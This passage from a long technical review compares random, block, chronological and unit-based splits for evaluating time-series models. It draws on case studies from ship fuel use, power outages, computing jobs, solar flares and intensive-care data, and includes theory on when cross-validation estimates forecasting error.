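| Contiguous time blocks, five folds | 0.93 ± 0.06 |
| Rolling origin, eight origins | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Final 25% of each class | 0.80 |

Removing the near-copies lowered the score by 0.03. Requiring the test data to come after the training data lowered it by another 0.05 on average over the eight origins, and by 0.13 in the final period. Hoque and colleagues conclude that change over time explains more of the drop than adjacent windows do. Smaller training sets could also explain part of it, since the earliest origin has only half of each class's windows to train on. But scores mostly fell at later origins, where there was more training data, which supports their explanation.

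They repeated the shuffled and rolling-origin tests with four other types of model, and all four scored lower with rolling origins. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.87, was for a neural network that takes the current window and the four before it as input. Under shuffling, that input shares windows with many of the training examples. The network ranked first of the five models under shuffling but third with rolling origins. Even logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 0.86 to 0.79, so shuffling can overstate the skill of inflexible models too, although it did not on the icebreaker.

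The recording of each class lasted only minutes, and its 204 to 352 half-second windows contain 102 to 176 seconds of data, so the test data come at most a few minutes after the training data. The dataset's makers also recorded each class in a separate session, so a classifier can score well by recognising the session instead of the attack. No split by time fixes this, because the training and test data still come from the same sessions. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat all of these scores as upper bounds.

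*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) uses a simulation to isolate the apparent skill that near-copies can produce on their own. It generates pure noise and has a model predict the sum of the next 20 values, which is impossible. Shuffled folds still gave an apparent skill of 0.318, because targets at neighbouring times share 19 of their 20 terms. Contiguous folds gave 0.004, and adding a 20-step buffer gave 0.000, both indistinguishable from zero. Contiguous folds were enough here because noise has no slow changes to interpolate. The simulation does not show how they perform on records that do change slowly, such as those affected by instrument wear or hull fouling.

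The two operational records are weak evidence of how much block-randomised splits overstate skill. In each record, nearly every model scored on both kinds of test did worse on average in the forward tests than on the blocks, as the theory predicts. But the gap was modest, about as large as the scatter between test periods or smaller. The fall from 0.99 to −0.36 is not a good estimate of the effect of block randomisation.

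### Storms and users that the training data already include

In some records the important unit is an event or a person, and a random split puts part of each one into training. Power outages are an example. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, predict how many customers lose electricity in each US East Coast county on a given day. From data for 2018 to 2023, they kept the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many outages, and trained XGBoost on weather and, in some versions, tree cover.

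A random 80:20 split of these data puts counties from the same storm in both the training and test sets. If one county in North Carolina is in the test set, most of its neighbours on the same day are in the training set, so the near-copies here are close in space as well as time. Essus and colleagues ran 20 such splits, then left out each of 13 states in turn, and then each of the 28 dates. They also compared hand-picked weather variables with the output of Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign.

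| Target and inputs | Random split | State left out | Event left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, weather variables | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Customers, weather and tree cover | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Customers, Prithvi WxC | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |
| Share of customers, weather variables | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| Share of customers, weather and tree cover | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| Share of customers, Prithvi WxC | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.088 |

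With hand-picked variables, leaving the test event out of training raised the error by about half for the number of customers and by about 30% for the share of customers. For both targets, the Prithvi inputs had the lowest error under the random split and the highest on unseen events, even though Prithvi's own training data covered the weather of the whole period. Essus and colleagues suggest overfitting as one explanation, since Prithvi describes each place and time with 2,560 numbers.

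Leaving out a state mattered much less when the target was the share of customers rather than the count. Counts depend heavily on a county's population, which a model can learn from other days in the same state, and using shares largely removes that advantage.

Under the random split, the models beat a baseline that predicts the average of the test values, with R² between 0.32 and 0.49. On held-out events, no version meaningfully beat that baseline when predicting the number of customers, whatever the type of event. When predicting the share of customers, the models beat it consistently on the six hurricanes but not on the eight winter storms or the 14 other events. They also did worse than the baseline in several states, including Delaware and Massachusetts.

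However, that baseline has an unfair advantage because it predicts the average of the test samples, which nobody knows before a storm arrives. A model that loses to it could still beat any baseline a utility could calculate in advance.

Leaving out one event, unlike splitting by date, also lets the model train on later storms. To predict Hurricane Florence in September 2018, the model trains on storms up to December 2023. The list includes 20 June and 22 June 2019 as separate events, so each is in the training data when the other is the test. The experiment measures what a model loses when it has seen no part of the test storm but can still learn from every later one. A real forecast in 2018 would have had far fewer storms to learn from. The study also picked its dates by how many outages they turned out to have, so the errors apply to days already known to have been bad.

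Users have the same effect on records of computing jobs as storms have on records of outages. In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) try to predict how long jobs will run on AuverGrid, a group of computer clusters in the Auvergne region of France. Their data covered 347,611 jobs, and they used only information available when each job was submitted: the user, the program, the requested resources and the arrival time. They excluded anything recorded later, such as the memory used, so that kind of leakage does not explain the remaining difference between their scores.

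The best R² in random five-fold tests was 0.700, from a method that averages the runtimes of the most similar training jobs. On the last 20% of jobs, the best was 0.239, from CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that handles categories such as user names directly. The mean absolute error rose from about two hours to seven and a half. The two R² scores come from different models, so the drop does not show how much any one model's score fell.

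Simple rules based on past runtimes give a like-for-like comparison, because Shafin and Ahmed scored the same rules under both splits:

| Rule | R², random 80:20 split | R², last 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all training jobs | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| Median of the user's earlier jobs | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Moving average of the user's earlier jobs | 0.64 | −0.16 |

The moving average gives the most weight to the user's latest jobs. People often submit many similar jobs in a row, and under a random split most of the jobs submitted just before and after a test job are in the training set. Under a date split, the user's history ends at the cut, so the moving average bases all later predictions on the jobs that user was submitting before then.

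Unlike in the other examples, all of the user rules here use only jobs submitted before the test job, even under the random split. Later data therefore cannot explain the fall from 0.64 to −0.16, which must come from less recent history under the date cut, together with any change in the workload. A scheduler that updates its records every day would have more recent history than the date cut allows and might do better than −0.16, but it would not reach 0.64. The rule counts a job as history as soon as it is submitted, and the average job takes about seven hours, so under the random split it uses some runtimes from jobs that would still be running.

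On the later jobs, CatBoost's mean absolute error was 27,019 seconds, compared with 27,016 for predicting the median of the user's earlier jobs, so by that measure it has no skill over the simple rule. Its score of 0.239 is better than those of the simple rules only because the score uses squared errors, which depend heavily on the longest jobs.

Even so, a weak forecast can be useful. Shafin and Ahmed simulated a single server that runs the job with the shortest predicted runtime first. Although the predictions had an R² of only 0.24, the average waiting time was 51% lower than when the server took jobs in order of arrival. With perfect knowledge of the runtimes, it would have been 76% lower. The savings on a real grid could be quite different, because it has many machines, priorities and reservations.

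### Records where the split mattered little

Astronomers can find a planet by measuring how its star's light shifts as the planet pulls the star towards and away from us. The shifts are tiny, and activity on the star's surface easily hides them. Gómez-Vargas, Dumusque and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Doppler Shifts in Radial-Velocity Data with Deep Learning*, train a neural network to separate the shifts caused by planets from the effects of this activity. They add the signals of imaginary planets to 2,036 daily spectra of the Sun from 2015 to 2024 and use the network to recover the added shift, without giving it the dates.

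The main test used 400 spectra held out at random, and the network reliably found planets that move the star by 0.35 metres per second or more. Five-fold cross-validation lowered the limit to 0.20 metres per second. This drop is not in itself a sign of leakage, because cross-validation gave the search for a repeating signal 2,036 predictions instead of 400.

Gómez-Vargas and colleagues also separated training and test data in time, and this changed the results little. The test set was the oldest data, so the network trained on later spectra and predicted earlier ones. This split removes most of the near-copies, but it does not test forecasting. If the instrument ages, for example, the network has already been trained on spectra from the aged instrument. The researchers regard the chronological test as the more conservative one, but say that similarities between neighbouring days may still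 make their lowest detection limits look better than they are.

The difference is probably small because the researchers created the target themselves, with random timing. The Sun looks much the same on consecutive days, but the shift added to yesterday's training spectrum cannot be used to predict the shift added to today's test spectrum. A network that memorises neighbouring spectra could at best learn that week's solar activity and subtract it. On the icebreaker, by contrast, the reading from one second earlier is nearly the same as the target value.

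*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests three models that predict whether someone will click on an online advert. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one. At the first forecast origin, a random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the nearest later day did. At a second origin, the difference was below 0.001 for all three models. Even at the first origin, the random split's advantage over the four later test days ranged from −0.004 to 0.016, so AUC was slightly higher on some later days than on the random split.

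Ranking measures can miss errors in the predicted probabilities, though. If people click less often on every advert next week, the order of the adverts can stay the same while all the predicted probabilities are too high. In the same comparison, the relative differences were larger in how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual click rates than in ranking. For the simplest of the three models, this match looked about twice as good on the random split as on the nearest later day, at both origins.

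### What goes with a large difference

The most obvious warning sign is sampling that is frequent compared with how quickly the target changes. The icebreaker record has a reading every second, and its scores fall the most of any here.

Models that can reproduce individual training examples tend to lose the most skill when tested on forecasting. On the icebreaker, the tree models did much worse while the linear models improved on the same readings. Among the rules for predicting job runtimes, the one that follows recent jobs most closely lost the most skill, and the median of all jobs lost none. The logistic regression in the smart-grid tests is the exception, and it shows that a simple model can also do worse when conditions change.

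The number of separate events matters more than the number of rows. The outage data contain many counties but only 28 dates. According to Essus and colleagues, a series of earlier outage studies in New England also held out whole storms, but had 373 of them and reported R² values of up to 0.8. The scores are not directly comparable because those studies covered a smaller region and used the logarithm of the number of customers, but a new storm is much more likely to resemble one of 373 storms than one of 27. Similarly, a model split by date can still predict well if the training months already cover the conditions that come later. Chittamuru and colleagues describe work by Zhou and colleagues (2023) on two tuna-fishing vessels, in which at least 90% of predictions for later, unseen months were within 15% of the true fuel use.

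The size of the overstatement also depends on whether knowing the storm, voyage or user helps to predict the target. It does for outages and computing jobs, so a random split lets the model use what it learned from other records of the same storm or user. A random split helps the model much less in the radial-velocity data, because the added signal is unrelated to the date.

The last factor is what changed after the cut, which no one can determine from the training data. The icebreaker's draft stayed fixed, which made the tree models less accurate, and the last fifth of its record was slightly easier for linear models to predict. A cut at another date could have produced a smaller or larger gap, as the second origin in the advertising data shows. A small gap at a single cut is therefore weak evidence that a random split is safe for that record.

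## Deciding which split matches the use of the model

An analyst can choose the split before training a model, because the choice depends on how people will use it. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, gives this advice for models that predict events from the records of machines, loans and hospital patients. The analyst then keeps to that split whatever later checks of the data show.

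### Three questions to answer first

The analyst starts by listing every input that will be known when the model runs, with the time it arrives. The list also records whether anyone will have measured the target before the run and, if so, how recently.

Next comes the position of the target period. Only if it lies in the past can the model use readings from after it.

The last question is whether the unit, Hendel's term for a machine, site or person, is new to the model. A model trained on a ship's earlier voyages has information about that ship, and that advantage is legitimate only if the model will be used on the same ship.

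The same record can require different tests, depending on how the model will be used. Suppose the icebreaker's fuel meter failed for a week last October and the owner wants the missing figures. Withholding random weeks is a fair test of a model that fills this gap, as it was for the reservoir's failed probe. If the owner wants to budget fuel for next summer, the test data must come after the training data, and the model can use only inputs that a planner has before departure. If the owner wants estimates for a sister ship that has never had a fuel meter, the model must be tested on another ship that has one, so splitting the icebreaker's record is not enough.

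| Use | What is known | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Fill missing readings | The record before and after the gap | Block-randomised, with blocks about as long as the real gaps |
| Estimate an unmeasured quantity now | Other instruments' readings up to now | Chronological, with current inputs; also hold out whole units if the model will run on new ones |
| Forecast a known unit | That unit's record up to the forecast origin | Chronological, with the same units in training and test |
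| Forecast a new unit | Other units' records up to the forecast origin, and whatever the new unit has recorded so far | Chronological, with the test units left out of training |

A model that estimates the current value of a quantity needs a test period later than its training data, even though its forecast horizon is zero. The relation between inputs and target can drift after measurements of the target stop, and only later data can show how accurate the model remains.

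In gap filling, a buffer around the test blocks makes the test harder than the task, because a real gap has readings right up to its edges and the operator can use them.

Some models have more than one use. A hospital may want predictions both for patients already on the ward and for those who arrive tomorrow. It then needs a test for each use and should report the scores separately.

### Where block-randomised splits are right

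Block-randomised splits most clearly suit models used to fill gaps. Roberts and colleagues also accept randomly chosen test points if a model will predict only within the same period and places as its training data, or for the same individuals, and will not be used to draw conclusions about causes. Random points are too lenient a test for filling a week-long gap, because they leave neighbouring readings in the training data that would be missing in a real gap.

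Blocks also suit a model that corrects or combines measurements from a period already on record. In *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026) merged the readings of several cheap sensors of fine airborne particles (PM2.5) into one estimate. They kept the values from an accurate reference instrument for testing, so the model learned each sensor's bias and reliability without them. For one set of sensors mounted side by side, they cut the record into seven-day blocks with 36 hours between them and divided whole blocks among training, validation, calibration and test sets in the proportions 60:10:15:15. They wanted the training data to include patterns from across the year, because particle levels are strongly seasonal and some sensor records are short.

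Aytin and colleagues chose the 36-hour buffer from the autocorrelation of the sensors' errors. The autocorrelation was outside the range expected from noise at a lag of 24 hours and inside it at 36, but rose again at 48 and 72. They attribute the later rises to multi-day cycles, which they do not expect to cause leakage between neighbouring blocks. This is open to question, because errors that follow a daily cycle are in opposite phases 36 hours apart, which lowers the correlation at that lag. The low value is therefore weak evidence that the errors are unrelated at lags of 36 hours or more.

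On the test blocks, the model had an RMSE of 2.57, against 2.60 for averaging the sensors, a skill of about 0.01. Its mean absolute error was slightly worse than that of the average. These scores support only the claim that the model does about as well as averaging for these sensors, at this site, within the recorded period. Someone correcting a finished year of readings could rely on that.

The scores cannot show how well the model would do next year. Aytin and colleagues note that cheap sensors have biases that change as they drift. Because the blocks are spread over the record, the model may in effect interpolate that drift. The same study used a chronological split for sensors in Antwerp, again with 36-hour buffers, and the model's RMSE was 24% lower than the average's. The Antwerp sensors were of different types and had larger biases for the model to correct, so this result does not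 mean that the model forecasts better than it interpolates.

Some tasks involve no prediction in time. *SARD* (2025) describes a system that finds active regions, patches of strong magnetic field, in images of the Sun. Its training data come from three stretches between July 2011 and December 2019. Two of the three test sets fall between those stretches, and the third comes before them. Together the test sets cover times when active regions were dense, moderately common and sparse. A 14-day buffer, the time a region takes to cross the visible disk, keeps any region from appearing in both training and test data. The system only marks what is already in an image, so training on later images gives it no unfair advantage if the purpose is to catalogue an archive.

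### When blocks make a test too hard

Roberts and colleagues argue for blocking because a model can wrongly attribute the effects of unmeasured influences, like those in their antelope example, to its inputs. A statistical model that allows for autocorrelation does not fully solve this problem, because the inputs may already have absorbed the dependence, leaving none visible in the errors. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend blocks wherever observations close together in time or space, or from the same animal, tend to be alike, even if the errors look independent.

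In one of their simulations, they generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, fitted a random forest to each and measured its true error on the other 99. The model's errors were correlated over a distance of about 10 cells, and the blocks had to be substantially wider than that to give a good estimate of the true error. When they held out single cells instead, a buffer of about 10 cells was enough.

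They warn that blocks can force a model to extrapolate, by which they mean predicting from input values, or combinations of values, that its training data lack, whatever the date. If the model will only face familiar conditions, such a test overstates its error. In the simulated landscapes, the blocked estimates were closest to the true error after the researchers had removed test cells with conditions unlike those in training. In another simulation, of body mass in related species, only the coarsest blocks and the widest buffer overstated the error. In these simulations, the overstatement was smaller than the amount by which random splits understated the error.

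To limit it, they advise making blocks no larger than necessary, keeping as much data as possible for training, and spreading the range of each input evenly across the blocks. For the reservoir, that means holding out weeks from every season instead of one whole summer.

Spreading the blocks evenly is good advice for gap filling, but it can mislead a forecaster. Next winter may well be colder than any on record, and evenly spread blocks don't test whether the model can extrapolate to such conditions. The need to extrapolate is a fault in the test only if the model won't have to extrapolate in use.

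### Solar flares: splitting by date or by active region

Solar physicists disagree about which split matches the use of a flare-prediction model. A flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun, and strong ones can disrupt satellites, radio and power grids. Flares are classed by strength as A, B, C, M or X, each class ten times as strong as the one before. A typical model takes magnetic measurements of one active region and predicts whether it will produce a flare above some class in the next 24 hours.

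Researchers usually score these models by the *true skill statistic*:

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{TP}{P} - \frac{FP}{N}$$

$P$ is the number of test samples followed by a flare, and $TP$ is how many of those the model flagged. $N$ is the number not followed by a flare, and $FP$ is how many of those the model flagged. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.

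The statistic does not depend on how common flares are in the test set, which helps when comparing active years with quiet ones. But a model can score well despite many false alarms. Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, give the example of 100 flare samples and 5,000 quiet ones. A model that catches 80 flares with no false alarms and one that catches 90 with 500 false alarms both score 0.8.

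They used a dataset of 4,075 active regions over nine years, divided into five successive periods. Its samples start one hour apart, so the 24-hour windows that determine the labels of successive samples overlap by 23 hours. The TSS averaged 0.92 (standard deviation 0.03) when they trained and tested a classifier on random samples from the same period, but 0.60 (standard deviation 0.09) when they trained on one period and tested on another.

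Ahmadzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised near-copies. Changes in the Sun between periods could also explain part of it, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

The 0.60 is not a pure forecasting score either, because the researchers tested every pair of periods in both directions. Half of the tests therefore train on a later period and predict an earlier one. Scaling the inputs by the smallest and largest values from both periods together gave a mean TSS of 0.60, while scaling each period by its own extremes gave 0.27. Both methods use values from the whole test period, which a forecaster would not have.

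Nobody in this dispute defends random samples. The disagreement is over what should replace them.

#### The case for active regions

The Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years, so splitting the data by date can put the active years in the training set and the quiet years in the test set. Sun, Bobra and colleagues explain in *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* (2022) that assigning whole active regions to training or test avoids this, because both sets then contain regions from all phases of the cycle. Zhao, Chen and colleagues add in *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) that some test years may contain no major flares. Only 527 of their 134,250 samples precede an X-class flare. Because the samples are 96 minutes apart, up to 15 can precede the same flare, so the 527 samples may come from only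 a few dozen flares.

Sun and colleagues also point out a drawback of splitting by region. Flares in different regions can occur together, which physicists call sympathetic flaring. If one of those regions is in the training set and the other is in the test set, information leaks between them. A region split also lets a model train on years after the test sample. If a study reports only this split, readers cannot tell how much either effect adds to the score.

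#### The case for dates

A forecaster in 2012 has no data from 2014. Vural, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Global Cross-Time Attention Fusion for Enhanced Solar Flare Prediction*, therefore train on one of the same five periods and test on the next, which gives four tests. Coping with any change in the Sun's behaviour between periods is part of an operational forecaster's task, although one side treats such changes as a defect of the date split.

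A single date split tests only one change in the solar cycle, and perhaps very few strong flares. A long record reduces this weakness. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) compares the US agency's forecasts with simple models retrained every month on all earlier months. The test months span more than two solar cycles. Models that need detailed magnetic maps have a shorter record, because the best series begins in 2010. Sun and colleagues extended their record back to 1996 using coarser maps.

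#### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ in how they split their data. *PRESOL* (2025), a web-based forecasting tool, assigns active regions to each set at random while preserving the mix of flare classes. *JW-FD_V2* (2026), a 15-year dataset, comes with a fixed 8:1:1 split by region, so anyone who uses it as supplied also uses that split. *EVEREST* (2026) splits flare data by region, to match earlier work, and industrial sensor data by date.

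By contrast, *SHAPE* (2026) trains on the first 85% of its daily series and reports results for the latest 100 event-days, predicting each from the 12 before it. This split is strictly chronological, but 100 event-days are a small part of an 11-year cycle.

Other papers compromise between random and chronological splits. *SuryaBench* (2025) advises sampling the whole solar cycle but keeping training and test data at least half a solar rotation (about two weeks) apart. *ARENA* (2026) validates on two months of each year, with a one-month buffer. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026) also avoids a random partition, because images an hour apart are alike and flares are cyclical. Holding out months from every year removes near-copies and balances the phases of the cycle, but training still includes later years, so the evaluation is still interpolation.

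Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, tested one model on samples from regions that were absent from training and on new samples from regions that were present. The scores differed only slightly, and the TSS for both sets together was 0.748. The difference may be smaller than the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 because Zheng and colleagues kept only one quiet sample per region per day, which removes many near-copies. Neither test set was separated from training by date, so the result does not measure skill in later years.

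The two splits support different claims. A region split can show that a model distinguishes regions about to flare from quiet ones, in years like those it trained on. Zhao and colleagues' TSS of 0.661 for flares of class C and above is a result of this kind. A claim about next year's flares requires a date split, preferably repeated over several phases of the solar cycle.

### New units and later periods

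A date cut in flare data also leaves nearly every active region entirely on one side, because each one crosses the visible disk in about two weeks. Hard drives and mortgages, however, last for years. When Hendel placed a date cut after 80% of the records, 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans had records on both sides. A date cut therefore does not test a model on new drives, just as holding out drives does not test it on a later period.

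To measure how much familiar units help, Hendel trained each model twice and scored both versions on the same test records. One training set included other records of the test units, while the other had the same number of records from different units. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with the first training set.

| Test | Hard drives | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.045 | 0.061 |
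| After a date cut | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| After a date cut, with a buffer | 0.019 | 0.032 |

For drives, the advantage was almost as large with the date cut as without it. Adding a buffer made the advantage smaller, and for drives it was no longer clearly different from zero. But drives can still be recognised across a buffer. Hendel also trained a classifier to tell whether two records came from the same drive, and it was almost never wrong, even when the records were three to six months apart.

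These figures probably exaggerate how much recognising a drive helps in forecasting. Every record of a drive that failed was labelled positive, however early it was, so recognising the drive was enough to determine the label.

A second experiment, closer to real use, tested predictions of whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours in intensive-care patients. The AUC was 0.887 when hours were split at random, so that a patient's hours could be in both the training and test data, and 0.740 when all the test patients were new. In both cases, missing values were filled with the patient's last measured value. These repeated values make patients easier to recognise, and the random split made this way of filling gaps look more than three times as helpful as it was for new patients.

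Hendel then limited the training data from test patients to earlier hours whose outcomes were already known at the time of prediction, and the advantage disappeared. Having the same patient in training and test is not leakage in itself, provided the model will be used on known patients and trains only on their past. In this case the earlier hours provided little information, because none of them was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

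If a model will be used on new units, such as animals that were not in the training data, whole units should be held out for testing. Roberts and colleagues give an example that uses data from 43 elk with satellite collars. A model of where the elk choose to go seemed outstanding when each animal's positions were spread over training and test, but did notably worse when tested on elk that were left out of training. Choosing test elk whose home ranges did not overlap with those of the training elk lowered the score no further, so the individual animal was the right unit to hold out.

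A model can also fail the two kinds of test for different reasons. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses data from 207 towers measuring the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. One test trains on 2015 to 2018 and predicts 2019 to 2022 at the same sites. Another holds out 40 random sites, and a third holds out the 40 hottest. The inputs differed least from training in the later years at known sites, more at random new sites, and most at the hottest sites. But the relation between the inputs and water loss changed more over time at known sites than between random sites. An analyst who held out only sites would have missed much of that change.

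An analyst with enough data can test performance on new drives and in later periods at once. Suppose 1,000 drives have equally long records over the same period, and the analyst sets aside 200 drives and the last fifth of the period. The model trains on the earlier records of the other 800 drives (64% of the data). The later records of those 800 (16%) test forecasts for known drives, and the earlier records of the 200 (16%) test new drives in a familiar period. The remaining 4% test new drives in a later period, which is the hardest task and has the least test data.

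## When cross-validation still estimates forecasting error

Requiring a chronological test for every forecasting model has drawbacks. With 1,000 readings, holding out the last fifth leaves 200 test values, all from one period that may have been unusually calm or volatile. Tenfold cross-validation tests on all 1,000 readings and trains on 900 at a time. The difference matters most for short records. Three years of monthly sales give 36 readings, and the last fifth contains only seven.

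Cross-validation also lets the model train on data from after the test period, so it normally tests interpolation. For one class of models, however, the later data give little or no unfair advantage.

### The variants

Suppose a model predicts each reading from the five before it. The analyst turns the record into 1,000 rows, each with five inputs and one target.

*Shuffled k-fold* cross-validation is the usual form. With ten random folds of 100 rows, it is a random-point split carried out ten times.

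*Contiguous-block k-fold* cross-validation does not shuffle the rows. The first 100 rows form one fold, the next 100 another, and so on. Each block is the test set once, and for every block except the last, the training set includes later data.

Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994) proposed a different remedy: test on one row at a time and remove the $h$ rows on either side of it from training. With $h$ at 5, the model trains on 989 rows, and the analyst has to fit it 1,000 times, once for each row. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) describes this method and its successors.

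Removing the training rows near each test row works badly with shuffled folds. A training row is kept only if none of the ten rows around it is in the test fold, which happens about 35% of the time. If the model uses 30 past readings and the analyst removes 30 rows on each side, fewer than 1% of the training rows remain.

Racine showed in 2000 that the one-row version does not reliably find the right model, however long the record. He tested on blocks of $2v+1$ rows instead, with a buffer of $h$ rows on each side, and moved the block forward one row at a time. For a record of 1,000 rows, with $v$ at 50 and $h$ at 5, this requires 900 fits, each trained on 889 rows and tested on 101. Most later studies reduce the computation by using ten separate blocks with a buffer around each.

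### The result for autoregressive models

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that even shuffled cross-validation can be valid for forecasting if the model is purely autoregressive and its errors are uncorrelated with one another. A purely autoregressive model uses only earlier values of the series it predicts as inputs. For its errors to be uncorrelated, those inputs generally must include every lag that matters. The argument also assumes that the series is stationary.

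These conditions help because an autoregressive model never receives the following day's reading as an input, so it cannot interpolate. Later rows are more examples of how one day's value depends on the previous day's, and in a stationary series that relation is the same every year.

The algebra is short. Write each reading as $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the part that past values determine and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new shock. Let $\tilde\mu_t$ be the prediction of a model fitted without row $t$. The squared error on that row is

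$$(y_t-\tilde\mu_t)^2 = \varepsilon_t^2 + (\mu_t-\tilde\mu_t)^2 + 2\,\varepsilon_t(\mu_t-\tilde\mu_t)$$

A forecaster also faces the shock's variance and the squared error in the fitted relation. Cross-validation therefore estimates forecasting error correctly on average if the last term averages to zero. That term is the covariance between predictions and unexplained fluctuations that Rabinowicz and Rosset use to measure the bias of cross-validation.

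For independent observations the term is zero, because a model fitted without row $t$ does not depend on $\varepsilon_t$. In a time series, the shock affects later readings, which are in the training data. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that the term is therefore not zero in general, even if every shock has an expected value of zero given all earlier ones. Many researchers had assumed since a 1992 paper by Burman and Nolan that this property was enough to make the term zero. Lusompa's counterexample is a first-order autoregression fitted with the correct model. The term is guaranteed to be zero only for the last reading, because its shock has no later readings to affect.

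Lusompa accepts that the bias disappears as the record grows, but gives no figures for its size. In the simplest case, a first-order autoregression with independent, normally distributed shocks, the bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the record's length. The error from estimating the coefficient shrinks only as one over the length, so in a record of several hundred readings the bias should usually be the smaller problem. It could matter more in short records, or when two candidate models are nearly equal, because it can differ between them and change which one scores better. In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) raise the separate concern that theoretical results for very large samples overlook how much chance variation affects accuracy.

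### Checking the residuals

An analyst can partly test the condition on the errors. The usual tool is the Ljung-Box test, which combines the autocorrelations of the residuals (the measured values minus the predictions) into one number:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of residuals, $r_k$ is their autocorrelation at lag $k$, and $h$ is the number of lags tested. A large $Q$ indicates that the residuals are correlated. The analyst compares $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution. *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* (Hyndman, 2014) gives the degrees of freedom as $h$ minus the number of estimated parameters.

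Caceres and Hyndman built this check into `CVar`, an R function that cross-validates neural networks whose inputs are past values. They warn in the documentation that if the test is significant, the model is underfitting and should not be used, and its cross-validated error may be too low. Their example is the number of lynx trapped in Canada each year from 1821 to 1934. With five shuffled folds, the RMSE averages 962 animals, with a standard deviation of 342 across folds. The test's p-value is 0.45, so there is no sign of correlated errors.

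A high p-value is only weak evidence that the residuals are uncorrelated, though, especially if the test covers many lags. Suppose 200 residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag one and none at longer lags. Testing only the first lag gives a $Q$ of 8.1, well above the 5% threshold of 3.8 (ignoring any adjustment for estimated parameters). If the analyst tests 24 lags, the default in `CVar`, the other 23 add about 23 to $Q$ by chance. The total of about 31 is below the threshold of 36.4, so the test would usually miss the correlation. The first few autocorrelations are therefore worth checking separately.

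### Common practices that break the conditions

Adding the date as an input is the most obvious way to make cross-validation unreliable as an estimate of forecasting error, because the model is then no longer purely autoregressive and can interpolate any slow change that the lags don't capture.

The theorem also does not cover models with outside inputs such as weather or price, though these inputs need not make cross-validation misleading. Lusompa points out that the bias is zero if the shocks are unrelated to one another and to every input, past and future, but he considers this unrealistic for most time series. If an unexpected rise in electricity demand pushes up tomorrow's price, for example, today's shock is related to a later input. The icebreaker's models receive no past fuel readings, so their high scores under a random split do not contradict the theorem.

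An underfitted model can violate the condition on the errors even without extra inputs. If demand depends on the same day last week and the model uses only the previous three days, its errors will repeat from week to week. The test and training rows then share some of the pattern the model missed.

Forecasting several steps ahead with one model also produces correlated errors, even with the right lags, because a forecast made today for next Friday and one made tomorrow for next Saturday miss most of the same shocks. The simulation that found apparent skill in predicting sums of pure noise was an extreme case of overlapping targets.

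Drift is harder to detect. The residuals may look random throughout the record, but if the relation between the predictors and the target changes next month, cross-validation cannot estimate how much the forecasts will worsen, because its error estimate holds only if that relation stays the same.

### Experiments on stationary and changing series

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared cross-validation with testing on the final block of a series, using both simulated stationary series and real ones. They found that cross-validation caused no practical problems and gave more stable error estimates. They still recommended contiguous blocks, and limited their conclusions to stationary series.

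The simulations for the 2018 theorem used three stationary processes, with 1,000 series of 200 values from each. Bergmeir and colleagues found that, as long as the model was correctly specified, shuffled cross-validation compared favourably with both testing on the end of the series and cross-validation that removes neighbouring rows.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* criticises both experiments for comparing several cross-validation folds with a single final test period. For a fairer comparison, it includes repeated hold-outs, a form of rolling-origin evaluation with randomly chosen origins. At each of ten origins, the model trains on the preceding observations, in a window covering 60% of the full record, and predicts the next 10% of the record.

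The study reserves the last 30% of each series and uses 11 schemes to estimate the model's error there from only the first 70%. The main model is Cubist, which combines decision rules with linear regressions and here receives only past values as inputs.

On simulated series of 200 values from the same three processes, no scheme was consistently best. For a process in which each value depends on the previous three, rolling-origin tests in blocks did best, and repeated hold-outs also beat cross-validation. For a moving-average process, in which each value depends on the current and previous shock, cross-validation did best and the rolling-origin tests did worst. The rolling-origin tests may have done poorly because their training sets were short. With 140 values in ten blocks, the earliest model trains on only about 14. Varying the series length from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect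 on the schemes' errors, which is evidence against the common argument that cross-validation is especially useful for small datasets.

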